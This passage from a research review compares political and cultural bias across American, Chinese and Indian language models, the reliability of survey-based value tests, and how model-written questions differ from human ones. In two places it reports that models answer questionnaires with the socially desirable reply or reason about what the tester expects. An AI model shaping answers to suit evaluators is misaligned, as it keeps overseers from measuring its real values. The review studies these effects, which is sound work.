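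In English, most of the Chinese models' average lean towards China comes from DeepSeek, which averaged −0.90 over the seven disputes. The other four averaged −0.05, so a user who writes in English might notice little difference between most Chinese models and a neutral one. ByteDance's model scored near zero partly because it often declined to take a side, which counts as zero. Contradictory answers to the two versions can also produce a score near zero. In Mandarin, all five Chinese models leaned clearly towards China, from −0.80 for GLM to −1.49 for DeepSeek.

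Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, found a similar spread with open questions and newer models. Ozerov, of the model evaluation company Vals AI, asked models hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China in five language settings. A response counted as leaning towards China if it agreed with official positions, defended government authority, or described the Chinese government in terms that a Western liberal democrat would find positive. DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3.8 Max leaned most towards China, and Grok 4.7 leaned least. But MiMo V2.6 Pro, a Chinese model, leaned less towards China than three American models did, including Gemini 4 Argon. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" and listed the main areas.

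Most models were more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, and the difference was much larger for the Chinese models. Telling a model that a US company was using it generally made it less favourable to China. DeepSeek's latest model often refused to answer, but other recent Chinese models rarely did. When those models leaned towards China, they often endorsed the official position.

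### Whether morality converges and politics does not

These results suggest that general moral values converge across models, while answers about national politics follow the maker's country. The studies use different scales, but each allows the effect of origin to be compared with the effect of language. In Haslett and colleagues' survey data, a match between the maker's country and the respondent's raised similarity by 0.008, about a fifth of the increase from a matching language. In Guey and colleagues' political data, the two effects were almost equal, so the effect of origin relative to language was about five times as large as in the survey data.

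The second study provides better evidence because it also tested the same 11 models, using the same method, on statements about cultural values, such as whether tradition matters more than individual autonomy. Every model leaned towards autonomy. On the same four-point-wide scale, the Chinese models leaned that way by 0.35 on average and the American ones by 0.32, so the national difference practically disappeared. These statements were only in English, but the political gap was still more than half a point in English alone.

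The reconciliation works less well beyond China and the United States. In Buyl and colleagues' study, the Arabic-oriented models Jais and Silma were at the conservative and nationalist extreme. They rated figures whom the researchers had tagged with equality, minority groups or human rights less favourably, and these are general values. Language may explain part of this, because the researchers questioned each model only in the languages it supports, so a region's average also depends on its mix of languages. Still, results from 20 American and Chinese models are weak evidence that values converge everywhere.

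Country of origin may also be too broad a category to explain a model's values. Among the American models answering in English, Gemini was much more favourable than Grok to figures associated with progressive causes. Among the Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen was warmer towards figures who stood for sustainability and disadvantaged groups, while Baidu's model favoured centralised planning. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu builds for the domestic market and Alibaba for an international one. If so, a company's intended customers may influence its model's values as much as its home country does.

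Chinese politics sometimes influences Chinese models' answers to questions that aren't about China. For *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), the think tank CEIAS asked models about human rights, opposition and ethnic minorities in other countries. Some Chinese models often stopped discussing the country and recited China's official positions instead. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports political bias even in DeepSeek-R1's content about culture and lifestyle. DeepSeek is also at the far end of the range in the other studies, so this result may reflect one company more than Chinese models in general.

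American and Chinese models give similar answers about personal morality. They differ most over Taiwan, Xinjiang and the South China Sea, where China has a firm official position on its own territory. China also has a firm position on American chip restrictions, but the Chinese models were neutral on that issue.

### Models built for one country

If makers passed on their national values, a model should be good at imitating people from its maker's country. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) tested this with Google's Gemma3-12B, the Polish model Bielik-11B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. It used a single World Values Survey question, "How important is God in your life?", with answers from 1 to 10. Each model answered 100 times as each of 63 personas, which combined a country, sex, age group and level of education. Slovakia stood in for Poland, which was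 missing from the survey round used.

For each persona, the researchers measured the Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and those of real people. This is the smallest average distance that answers would have to move along the ten-point scale for the two distributions to match. Dividing it by nine, the longest possible move, gives a score from 0 (identical) to 1.

| Model | China | Slovakia | United States |
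|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B (US) | 0.199 | 0.306 | 0.293 |
| Bielik-11B (Poland) | 0.173 | 0.249 | 0.288 |
| Qwen3-4B (China) | 0.436 | 0.286 | 0.348 |

None of the models did best on its own country, and Qwen's worst result was for China. Czolgowski and Iyasele attribute the other two models' good results on China to the shape of the distributions. Of the Chinese respondents, 52 percent answered 1, while the Americans' answers were more spread out, with 39 percent at 10. The average human answer was 2.8 in China and 6.7 in the United States. A model that stereotyped each country by always giving its most common answer would therefore have a much smaller distance for China, (2.8 − 1) / 9, or 0.20, than for the United States, (10 − 6.7) / 9, or 0.37.

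That can only be part of the explanation, because when a distribution has one tall peak, a model's distance is small only if its answers fall near that peak, which for Chinese personas is at a low number. The researchers describe Gemma as answering 7 for nearly every persona, but this can't hold for the Chinese ones. Constant answers of 7 would produce a distance of about 0.47, and Gemma's was 0.20, so it must have answered much lower for China, as Bielik did. Qwen, the Chinese model, missed the peak because it stayed at moderate to high numbers.

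This is thin evidence about values in general, because it concerns only one question about religion. Qwen had 4 billion parameters, while the other two models had 11 and 12 billion, so its failure may have more to do with size than with origin. Imitating a 60-year-old villager is also a different task from giving one's own answer.

Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2026), in *Fluent but Foreign*, looked at models that developers built specifically for India. They compared six of these with five global models on 94 opinion questions that divide Indians and Americans, and calculated how far each model tilts towards one public or the other:

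tilt = (S(model, India) − S(model, US)) / (1 − S(India, US))

S is the similarity between two distributions of answers, and it equals 1 when they are identical. The denominator is the largest tilt a question allows. If Indian and American answers have a similarity of 0.50, and a model's answers have a similarity of 0.45 to the Indian answers and 0.56 to the American ones, the tilt is (0.45 − 0.56) / 0.50, or −0.22.

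Sarvam-M, one of the strongest Indian models, tilted towards the United States by 22 percent on average. None of the six Indian models had a statistically reliable tilt towards India. Putting the questions in Hindi or telling the models to answer as an average Indian barely helped, with average changes of 0.02 to 0.06. On a separate set of ten World Values Survey questions, the average American answered more like the average Indian than any of the Indian models did, at least without special prompting.

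One question asks whether military rule would be a good way to govern. More than half of the Indian respondents considered it very or somewhat good, while 63 percent of the Americans chose "very bad". Sarvam-M put 98 percent of its probability on "very bad". That is far from both countries' answers, but it counts as American because the American answers cluster on the same option. As with the question about God, a model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer will resemble the country where more people chose that answer. Some of the measured tilt may come from this concentration, though the model still has to favor the option that Americans prefer.

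At least four of the six "Indian" models are American or French models that Indian developers trained further. Sarvam-M was built on France's Mistral-3.1-24B, and its answers leaned further towards the United States than the original model's did. The study therefore shows that extra training on Indian languages doesn't give a model Indian opinions, but it can't show how a model trained in India from the beginning would answer.

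### How reliable the surveys are

These comparisons assume that a model's answers to survey questions reflect its values, and there are good reasons to doubt that. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five leading models 180 opinion questions with data from 15 countries. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the number of an option instead of its text. All five models shifted their answers, even though neither change affects the meaning of a question. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shifts often exceeded 0.114, the standard deviation of the differences between countries. Two studies could therefore match the same model to different countries because they listed the options in a different order.

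Indirect tests were no more stable than direct ones. The researchers had models compare job application letters that differed in cultural tone, such as individualist versus collectivist. Asking models to give reasons before giving a rating shifted the preference between long-term and short-term orientation by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1.

Leaving out a neutral option can create a preference. Earlier work had suggested that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. Khan and colleagues got a similar ranking with a four-point scale that forced a choice. When they added a midpoint, GPT-4o chose "No preference" for every pair of countries. Ozerov also found that forcing yes-or-no answers changed the results, sometimes substantially. When forced, models also reasoned more often about which answer the tester expected.

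Telling a model to answer as someone from a particular country doesn't reliably make it answer as people there do. When Khan and colleagues tried this, the models' answers were about six times as far from human answers as different countries' answers were from one another. Using a program to optimise the prompt for this purpose reduced the ratio to about two. Models also vary greatly in whether a persona affects their answers. Münker (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, gave the moral questionnaire to several models under 19 national personas. The persona made a statistically detectable difference on 34 of the 36 items for Qwen 2.5 7B, but on only two for Mistral 7B.

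Similarity scores can mislead when a model's answers barely change from country to country. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' answers for all countries were close together near the middle of the scale. A country whose people also hold middling views will get a good score even if the model has learned nothing about it.

The objection has some good replies. Option-order effects can cancel out if researchers balance the design. Mistral Small's average agreement with Guey and colleagues' statements was 1.22 out of 2, but its score after the reversal was 0.05, or practically neutral. Agarwal and colleagues averaged each question over up to 24 orders of the options, and *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) uses two versions of each questionnaire with opposite orders. Khan and colleagues themselves warn against reading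 their results as proof that such surveys are fundamentally invalid.

Haslett and colleagues reported no such reversal, but their standardisation partly serves the same purpose. Subtracting a model's average rating removes any format effect that raises all of its ratings by the same amount. A format effect common to all 20 models also couldn't produce a difference between Chinese and American ones, but it might hide one, for instance if asking for only a number leads every model to give its safest answer.

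Balancing the options leaves open whether a model's answers are related to one another as people's are. A person's view of divorce, for example, helps predict their view of abortion. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, tested models for such relationships using World Values Survey data from five countries. A model could agree well with a population on average and still lack them. The result also depended on whether the model reasoned before answering and on how its answers were sampled. Libovický recommends letting models reason first, drawing dozens of answers to each question and reporting several measures.

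The hardest problem is that a model's answers to a values questionnaire may not predict its choices elsewhere. Huang and colleagues gave their ten models a standard values questionnaire as well as the Reddit dilemmas. The values a model endorsed in the questionnaire correlated at only 0.32 with the values behind its choices in the dilemmas. The correlation for people was not much higher, at 0.41. Rewording the prompt changed questionnaire scores by about 9 percent, against 2.5 percent for the dilemmas. *GYROval* (2026) reports that models answer questionnaire items consistently but lose that consistency on everyday requests. The suggested reason is that models recognise what a questionnaire is testing and give the socially desirable answer.

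### From answering a question to writing one

None of these studies recorded how models choose the subject, wording and answer options when they write their own questions, because a survey supplies all three. Three models might all rate corporal punishment as never justifiable, yet one might write "At what age should parents stop smacking a child?", another might write "Which alternatives to smacking work best?", and the third might never raise the subject.

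The survey results apply most directly to reference answers. If a model writes "Is it acceptable to smack a child?" and records "no" as correct, the task is much the same as in the survey. Replacing an American model with a Chinese one would probably change few of the answers to such moral questions. But either that replacement or writing the test in Mandarin might change many of the answers to questions about Taiwan.

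The surveys offer little more than a hypothesis about which subjects a model will choose when it writes questions. A model that rates care highly might plausibly write many questions about harm and few about loyalty or purity. But if a questionnaire predicts so little about how a model chooses among given options, it can hardly predict what the model will ask when it has no options to choose from.

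Open-ended studies are a better guide to wording. Ozerov found that some models inserted official Chinese terms implying that Taiwan is part of China, even in routine tasks not meant to be political. The same terms could appear in a geography question. A question about a Hong Kong activist has to introduce the person, and the descriptions in Buyl and colleagues' study suggest that the introduction would depend on the model and the language. When 115 Indian participants wrote essays for Agarwal and colleagues, suggestions from both GPT-4o and Sarvam-M introduced Westernised or exoticised phrasing, so a locally built question generator wouldn't necessarily solve the problem.

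To find out how a model's opinions affect the questions it writes, researchers would need to have models answer a survey and then write their own on the same broad subjects. People from several countries would then need to mark the assumptions in each new question.

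## How questions written by models differ from questions people ask

*The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (Borah, Jin and Mihalcea, 2025) makes the most direct comparison of model-written questions with human ones. Its method, CUEST (Curiosity Evaluation across Societies), compares questions that people in 18 countries posted on Yahoo! Answers, a public question-and-answer site, with questions that six models wrote on the same topics. The human questions varied more from country to country than the models' did, and the models came closest to human style for Western countries.

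The prompts told the models which country their persona came from, so CUEST can't show which countries a model would choose by itself. Most of its measures concern wording, and there are reasons to distrust its results on topics.

### Ten questions per topic, from a person who doesn't exist

The human set has 4,455 questions on 16 topics, from pets to politics. Of these, 570 came from the United Kingdom and only 52 each from Thailand and Vietnam. The set includes no questions from Japan, South Korea, or any country in Africa or the Middle East. The researchers used Google Translate to translate questions from local languages so that they could compare everything in English.

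Five of the models are American (GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and two sizes of Llama 3) and one, Qwen3-14B, is Chinese. The models were prompted to assume they were from a given country and to write questions on a given topic "based on your cultural context". Each model wrote ten questions per topic for each country, or 2,880 in all.

On the topic of family and relationships, a person in Argentina asked, "Do I miss someone with whom I didn't have a relationship?" Llama-3-8B, writing as an Argentine, produced "How to balance individual freedom with family responsibilities?" The person's question is odd and personal, while the model's is general and formal. The model's question also emphasizes values, since it assumes that freedom and family conflict. Textbooks use this tension to distinguish individualist societies from collectivist ones.

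People also asked more about other countries. One British user asked how the world would look if Britain had won the War of 1812. A Brazilian asked which side others would cheer for in a war between the United States and Russia, and users in Canada and the Philippines asked about people who dislike Americans. Llama's questions were about life within one country, such as "What role do public holidays and celebrations play in French society?" and one about common reasons for divorce in the UK.

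Borah and colleagues suspect that models learn these safe, generic patterns in post-training. A simpler explanation is the prompt, since a writer told to draw on their own cultural context will probably write about their own culture. The contrast is also based on selected examples rather than a count. Still, it suggests a problem with balancing a quiz by running one persona prompt per country. The questions would be spread evenly across countries, but they might leave out what people ask about their neighbours, their rivals and the United States.

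### Style varies less in the models' questions

CUEST scores style on four features. Ambiguity is the share of words that have several meanings, such as "bank", or that appear in the question as more than one part of speech. The rhetorical score counts devices such as repetition, alliteration and metaphor. A question is open-ended if it begins with a word like "what", "why" or "how" and a second model classifies it as having no direct answer. Cohesion measures how closely neighbouring sentences are connected, by averaging scores for shared words, linking words such as "however", and similar meaning.

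The human questions scored higher on ambiguity and cohesion, and the models' questions were more often open-ended. These measures are cruder than their names suggest. The cohesion formula compares each sentence with the next, so it needs at least two sentences, but every model question in the paper's first table has only one. People's questions may score higher only because some of them have a second sentence. Llama's question for Singapore, which begins "Can you discuss the impact of globalization", is open-ended, but it fails the test for open-endedness because "can" isn't on the list of opening words.

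The main result is that the human scores varied 2.7 times as much as the models' scores, with standard deviations of 0.0785 and 0.029. Borah and colleagues conclude that models flatten the differences between cultures.

Some of that gap comes from small sample sizes. If half of all questions in every country were open-ended, a sample of 52 questions would typically miss the true figure by about 7 percentage points (√(0.5 × 0.5 / 52) ≈ 0.069). With the study's actual sample sizes, the 18 human figures would then have a standard deviation of about 0.045 from sampling noise alone. Subtracting the variance due to this noise would leave a human spread of about 0.064, still more than twice the models' 0.029. This check is rough because it treats the reported figure as a single yes-or-no measure, but it suggests that small samples don't explain the whole gap.

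Two other features of the design bias the result in the same direction. First, the models wrote exactly ten questions on every topic, while the mix of human topics differed between countries. If people ask about cars in one style and about love in another, a country's average will shift with its topics. Second, machine translation affected only the human questions. One French question came out as "Does the multiplication of the arts give a culture nectar?", which can't be exactly what the person asked. I therefore trust the direction of the result more than its size.

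*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) supports the direction of that result with a different method. It asked models how people in 90 societies would judge everyday behaviour, and compared the estimates with survey data. In all 12 combinations of model and prompt, the estimates differed less between societies than the survey ratings did. Prompts in local languages sometimes widened the differences, but didn't consistently make the estimates more accurate. Of the two studies, only CUEST looks at questions rather than answers.

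### The Western advantage

For each country, Borah and colleagues also measured the average absolute difference between a model's style scores and the human ones. Western countries had the smallest differences and East Asia the largest, with Latin America and the rest of Asia mostly in between.

"East Asia" here means China and Taiwan, which together supplied 194 human questions. Each of the seven Western countries supplied at least 136, and five of them more than 300. With samples as small as China's 74, chance could easily change the order of countries with similar scores. The English-speaking countries may also have had an advantage because most of their questions didn't need translation. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Western group includes France, Germany and Italy.

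| Model | Distance from human style | Correlation with human topic ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.27 | −0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.28 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | 0.28 | −0.29 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.29 | −0.16 |
| GPT-5 | 0.42 | −0.22 |

The Chinese model's style was about as far from the human questions as that of most American models. GPT-5 was much further away, mainly because of its open-ended questions and rhetorical devices. The table includes only one Chinese model and averages over all 18 countries, so it is weak evidence about whether a model's origin matters. The smallest model did best, which the researchers attribute to more diverse training data or lighter post-training, but they didn't test either explanation directly.

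### Topic rankings that follow the alphabet

To compare topics, the researchers asked each model to rank the 16 topics by how interesting people in a country find them, and didn't use the questions the models wrote. They based the human ranking on the number of human questions about each topic. They then compared the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order, 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for a reversed one.

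The regional pattern disappeared. For Llama-3-8B, the model with the best average, correlations were highest for Argentina, Brazil and France and negative for the UK and Mexico. Borah and colleagues attribute the negative UK correlation to users caring more about the arts than about politics, whereas the model predicted an interest in politics.

Another explanation is that a program listed tied topics alphabetically. The published British ranking begins with arts and humanities, beauty and style, and business and finance. India's and Australia's begin with the same three, followed by cars and transportation. The leading topics are in alphabetical order in all nine countries with more than 300 questions, and in none of the nine with fewer, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Many topics probably had equal numbers of questions in the larger countries, perhaps because the researchers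 or the archive limited the number per topic.

If the correlations used those lists, they partly measure how well a model's ranking matches alphabetical order. The models' favourites included family, music, politics and society, which come in the middle or towards the end of the alphabet. This would make the correlations negative even if British users had no particular interest in the arts. The UK result is best ignored until someone checks the counts.

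The models' own rankings don't depend on the human data, so they are still informative. Llama-3-70B ranked family and relationships first for 16 of the 18 countries, all except France and Germany. GPT-4o ranked education first for seven countries, five of them in Asia, and politics first for the UK and the United States. Both models oversimplified the differences between countries, Llama by giving nearly all of them the same main interest and GPT-4o by following familiar stereotypes.

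### Theories of culture and the people who don't fit them

Borah and colleagues also scored the questions on seven contrasts from theories of how cultures differ, using LIWC, a program that counts words in categories such as pronouns and emotions. Four of the contrasts come from the social psychologist Geert Hofstede: individualism versus collectivism, avoidance versus tolerance of uncertainty, indulgence versus restraint, and long-term versus short-term thinking. The other three are openness to change versus conservation, explicit versus implicit communication, and rote versus holistic learning.

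The models' scores were again closer to the human scores in Western countries. But the questions people asked often didn't fit the theories. Questions from Mexico and Taiwan were the most individualist, the opposite of what Hofstede's theory predicts. Questions from Germany and France scored high on rote learning and those from Vietnam and China on holistic learning, which also reverses the usual expectation.

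The results on implicit communication fit the theory, although the paper describes them as the opposite of what one would expect. Questions from Indonesia, Mexico and Argentina were the most implicit and those from Italy, Germany and France the most explicit, as the theory predicts for Asia, Latin America and the West. The paper's conclusions about the theories should therefore be read with care. Mexico's scores are also based on only 54 questions.

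### Who the questions stand for

Fifty-two questions from Yahoo! Answers can't represent what people in Vietnam wonder about today, because the site closed in 2021 and its anonymous users were self-selected. But most of the people who posted the questions presumably wanted a reply. A model prompted to write ten questions about pets doesn't write them to get a reply, and this alone could make its questions more general.

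Most questions that models ask in conversation have a practical use. In *What Makes a Question Curious?*, Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026) sorted these questions in four collections of chats and found that only 17 to 28 percent explored a subject, for instance by asking for a cause or an unstated assumption. Many of the others asked for details of the task or whether the user wanted more. The study didn't compare countries.

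The personas are a bigger problem for CUEST. The prompt mentioned the model's supposed culture, which encouraged stereotypes, while nobody asked the Yahoo users to represent their country. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found that models playing survey respondents greatly overestimate how well a person's identity predicts their attitudes. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), telling a model which country to represent moved its answers only part of the way towards that country's, and its answers varied much less than real people's.

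Models both flatten the differences between countries and exaggerate the importance of nationality. This can happen when their answers vary too little within each country. Suppose people in two countries average 2 and 4 on a five-point question, with answers in both countries ranging from 1 to 5, but a model always gives 2.8 for one country and 3.2 for the other. The gap between the countries has shrunk from 2 to 0.4, yet nationality now predicts every answer. Persona-written questions could have the same fault, making countries look too similar and people within each country look almost identical.

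### Training a model to ask more like people

Borah and colleagues then tried to make Llama-3-8B's questions about Brazil, the UK and the Philippines more like those people ask. They trained it on Yahoo questions, on posts from a Reddit forum for each country, or on both. Some versions learned to write a question when told a person's country. Others learned to respond to a short remark with a question, using remarks that GPT-4o had invented to lead up to the questions. The researchers either retrained the whole model or left its weights unchanged and trained an adapter, a small set of added weights.

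The best versions closed up to half of the gap in style scores between model-written and human questions, averaged over the three countries. A model could close this gap by writing more like a forum user, while still asking about the same places and making the same assumptions about values.

Some results suggest that this is roughly what happened. Training on Reddit worked better than training on Yahoo, even though the human questions used for comparison came from Yahoo. The researchers think the Yahoo data suffered because they had expanded it to 1,000 examples per country by replacing and swapping words. On topics, only two of the 24 trained versions beat a plain persona prompt. The best version, with a correlation of 0.43, was trained on all three countries together. The same set-up trained on one country at a time reached only 0.23, below the prompt's 0.26. These figures also depend on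 the doubtful human rankings, and the top score among 24 versions usually overstates how good that version is.

The training made the model ask questions more often. The adapter version replied with a question about 75 percent of the time when given remarks such as one about the rituals at Brazilian football matches. The original model never did, even when the prompt told it to be curious.

Asking questions also improved results on tests of cultural knowledge. When the model wrote and answered one or two questions before each test item, its accuracy on a set about everyday customs rose from 48.5 to 49.6 percent. When the trained version wrote the questions, accuracy reached 56.2 percent. Extra reasoning might explain the small gain, but the larger one suggests that better questions helped.

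### What models write about without a subject

A persona prompt fixes both the country and the topic. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, instead gave 16 models openings that specify almost nothing, such as "Actually," or "Let's break this down.", and let them continue. They left out the formatting that normally marks a message as coming from a user. With that formatting, the models mostly asked what the user wanted to discuss. A model then labelled the subjects of the 256,000 outputs.

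Topics and formats differed between model families. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming in 27.1 percent of their outputs and mathematics in 24.6 percent. Meta's Llama models wrote the least technical material and favoured literature (9.1 percent), psychology and philosophy. DeepSeek wrote about religion the most, at 4.6 percent, and the published example quotes the Bible. Qwen often produced multiple-choice exam questions, which Kwon and Zou think reflects exam material in its training data.

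These preferences don't follow the maker's country. The two American families had the highest and lowest shares of output on programming and mathematics, with GPT-OSS at over half and Llama the lowest of the four. The Chinese families were in between, at 19.9 percent for DeepSeek and 22.7 percent for Qwen. A Chinese model also quoted the Gospels, which one would not predict from its origin.

Labels from two other models, used to check a sample, showed the same broad pattern, and a simple classifier identified which family had written a single output 80 percent of the time. The opening words also affected the topics. For example, "This article presents," led to more medicine and biology. GPT-OSS almost never wrote about law but did not necessarily do worse on legal tests, so a model's topic preferences should not be read as a measure of its ability.

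A request for a quiz gives a model much more direction than the prompt "Actually," does. Even so, if the request leaves the subject open, GPT-OSS might write more questions about algorithms and Llama more about novels. Kwon and Zou didn't count the countries mentioned in the outputs, so their results don't show which countries the novels would come from. The outputs are public, so someone could label the places in them.

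### Some generators cover more ground

*YourBench* (2025) compared models on a more realistic task. Its tool writes test questions from documents the user supplies, and its developers ran it with 26 models on the same recent documents, including news, legal texts and medical reports. They measured the breadth of each model's questions with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so questions with similar meanings have similar numbers.

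The breadth score combines the average distance between pairs of questions with entropy, which is calculated as it was for countries but over clusters of similar questions. Twenty annotators also judged whether 2,000 sampled questions were clear, sensible and answerable from the documents.

| Generator | Breadth (0 to 1) | Share of valid questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.93 | 81% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.90 | 90% |
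| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.80 | 91% |
| o3 mini | 0.26 | 96% |

OpenAI's o3 mini wrote the most reliable questions but the narrowest set, so a developer who chose a generator only for its low error rate would have ended up with the least breadth. DeepSeek V3 did well on both reliability and breadth, so a model doesn't have to be less accurate to cover more subjects. The breadth scores are relative to the other models tested, so 0.26 doesn't mean a quarter of all possible subjects.

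Questions can vary widely in meaning and still all be about one country. For example, fifty questions could cover Japanese trains, tax law, noodles, earthquakes and pop music. In YourBench, which countries can appear depends largely on the source documents. The tool's developers recommend using several generators together to widen the range of questions, but it is unknown whether this would also widen the range of countries.

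### Counting countries in the questions themselves

No study of cultural bias seems to have given models from several countries the same open-ended instructions for writing questions and then counted the countries or values that appear in those questions, though some have come close. Work on exam writing or survey design may contain such a count.

*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) used GPT-4o to choose topics sensitive to China or the United States and then write questions about them. It used no second generator for comparison. For *MAPLE* (2026), a model wrote questions about local news, but the prompt named the country each time, so the model did not choose it. The GPT-5.1 questions in CROQ had to avoid naming places, so they don't show which places the model would otherwise name.

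In *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), 20 models chose which of two questions to answer. They were slightly less likely to choose questions tied to a particular culture. If they also avoided such questions when writing, a general quiz might contain few questions specific to any culture. But choosing a question to answer is a different task from writing one, and the models often disagreed about which features each question had.

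In *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation*, Nguyen, Tieu and colleagues (2026) tested how long models' answers are in English and Norwegian. A model they call Tulu AI wrote their 20 questions on culture, and the paper prints them all.

| What the question refers to | Questions |
|---|---|
| Japan | 2 |
| Australia, Brazil, China, India, New Zealand | 1 each |
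| A wider region or a people (Europe, Africa, the Middle East, Inuit, Native Americans) | 1 each |
| No particular place or people | 8 |

Japan has the most questions here, as it did in CROQ, with one on the tea ceremony and one on the cherry blossom season. The other five countries have one each, and a lead of one question is no evidence of a preference. Normalized entropy over the six countries is 0.98, close to perfectly even, but that measure means little for only seven questions. The paper doesn't give the prompt, and another run might have produced a different list.

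Nearly all the questions about a place or people concern heritage, such as Holi, Carnival or the Dreamtime, and none is about what people there watch, argue about or do at work. Africa appears once, as a whole continent, in a question about masks in traditional ceremonies.

Microsoft's Copilot wrote another 40 questions for the study, on ethics and social life, and none of them mentions a country. Its ethics questions cover the principles of utilitarianism and the criticisms of deontology, both theories from Western philosophy. Confucianism appears only in Tulu's list, as an influence on Chinese culture. Different models wrote the two lists, so this contrast can't be attributed to a single model. But a test that combined them would treat Confucianism as part of Chinese culture rather than as a moral philosophy like the two Western theories.

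## How far the geography of training text explains the bias

The simplest explanation for these preferences is that models reproduce the balance of their training text. Suppose "Japan" follows the words "a traditional festival in" 500 times in that text, and "Malawi" follows them five times. Pretraining adjusts the model until its probabilities roughly match these frequencies, so Japan becomes about a hundred times as probable as Malawi after those words. The names of Japanese festivals also appear more often in the text, so the model can produce more detail about Japan once it has generated that name. When a request doesn't name a country, the model therefore often picks Japan and almost never Malawi.

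If the geography of training text explains the bias, models should favour the places with the most text and handle frequently mentioned places and customs best. Both predictions are only partly correct.

### Where web text comes from

Dunn and Adams (2020), in *Mapping Languages and Demographics with Georeferenced Corpora*, compared web text with population by country. They took 16.65 billion words, dated from 2014 to 2017, from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies much of the training text for language models. They assigned each page to a country by its domain, so a site ending in .ca counted as Canadian.

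| Region | Share of world population | Share of web words |
|---|---|---|
| South Asia | 23.3% | 2.7% |
| East Asia | 22.3% | 13.2% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 10.1% | 2.6% |
| Western Europe | 5.7% | 14.6% |
| North America | 4.8% | 1.4% |
| Eastern Europe | 2.4% | 27.4% |

Eastern Europe had roughly a hundred times as many words per person as South Asia. India's share of the words was 17.3 percentage points below its share of the population. Across countries, the correlation between words and population was 0.39, rising to 0.49 when the researchers adjusted population for internet access.

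North America's share is tiny because Dunn and Adams left out addresses ending in .com, which don't indicate a country, and American sites rarely use .us. This also excluded Indian sites on .com, so India's shortfall may be smaller than it looks. Counting country domains misses many websites. *AboutMe* (2024) located 63.2 percent of the English-language websites it studied by the places named on their "about" pages, while country domains covered only 10.38 percent.

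A newer measurement, *FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026), has much the same problem. It labelled the 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two open collections of web text for training models, by world region. Even using the whole web address, including any language or country setting, it found a region for only 25.61 percent of the documents. Among those, the amount of text varied between regions by a factor of more than 100.

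The differences between individual countries are far larger. The program found 1.33 billion documents in British English and 546 in Chichewa from Malawi. British English was the largest group, ahead of American English, almost certainly because of the .com problem. Even the program's most confident labels matched the region declared in the page's code only 41 percent of the time.

Sampling can also make a region seem absent from the training text. In an earlier version of their analysis, Al Ghussin and colleagues used only about a fiftieth of the English text, and the Caribbean appeared to lack material on every cultural topic. When they included all the English text, every world region had at least 50 documents on each topic.

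### Which places the text is about

A web page from one country may be mostly about another, as when a Polish travel site writes about Japan. The country a page is about should affect a model's choice of country more than the country it comes from. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a model to tag the places discussed in 860,000 documents from CulturaX, a large multilingual web collection. In English, the tags closely matched human annotators' tags.

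The table shows the results for English documents with cultural content next to the answers to CROQ's English questions, in which models had to choose a place.

| Country | Share of English cultural text | Mentions in CROQ's English answers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 18.13% | 2,028 |
| India | 8.25% | 695 |
| United Kingdom | 4.47% | 323 |
| Australia | 4.41% | 177 at most |
| Canada | 3.38% | 177 at most |
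| Japan | below 3.38% | 2,893 |

The United States, India and the United Kingdom come in the same order in both columns, as the data explanation predicts, but Japan doesn't fit that explanation at all. The answers are also more lopsided than the text. The United States has four times as much text as the United Kingdom but six times as many mentions, and Australia has almost as much text as the United Kingdom but at most about half the mentions. Uneven text can therefore explain some of the preference, but something else makes it stronger.

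The comparison also fails in Spanish. Spain was the subject of 31.54 percent of the cultural text and Mexico of 13.48 percent. Mexico had at most a fifth of the text about Spanish-speaking countries, but it received 41 percent of CROQ's own-country references in Spanish. That share fits Mexico's population better, since Mexico has more Spanish speakers than any other country. Mor-Lan and colleagues attribute the advantage of larger countries in LocQA to training, but they didn't measure how much text each country has, so their result can't show whether population matters separately.

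These shares are approximate. Sahu and colleagues sampled 100,000 English documents and 10,000 in each of the other languages, and CulturaX isn't the exact training set of any model in CROQ.

### Tracing dishes and clothes to training documents

A closer test compares a model's output with the documents it was trained on. Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, did this for OLMo-7B, whose training text is public and searchable. They gave it openings such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, she probably likes to eat" and collected 300 completions for each of 110 cultures, then did the same for clothing. A second model listed the dishes and garments in the completions.

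Their method, MEMOED, decides whether the model produced an item because its training text ties the item to that culture. It first looks for documents that mention both and scores each one by how much it concentrates on the culture:

score = log₂(mentions of the culture / mentions of all other cultures)

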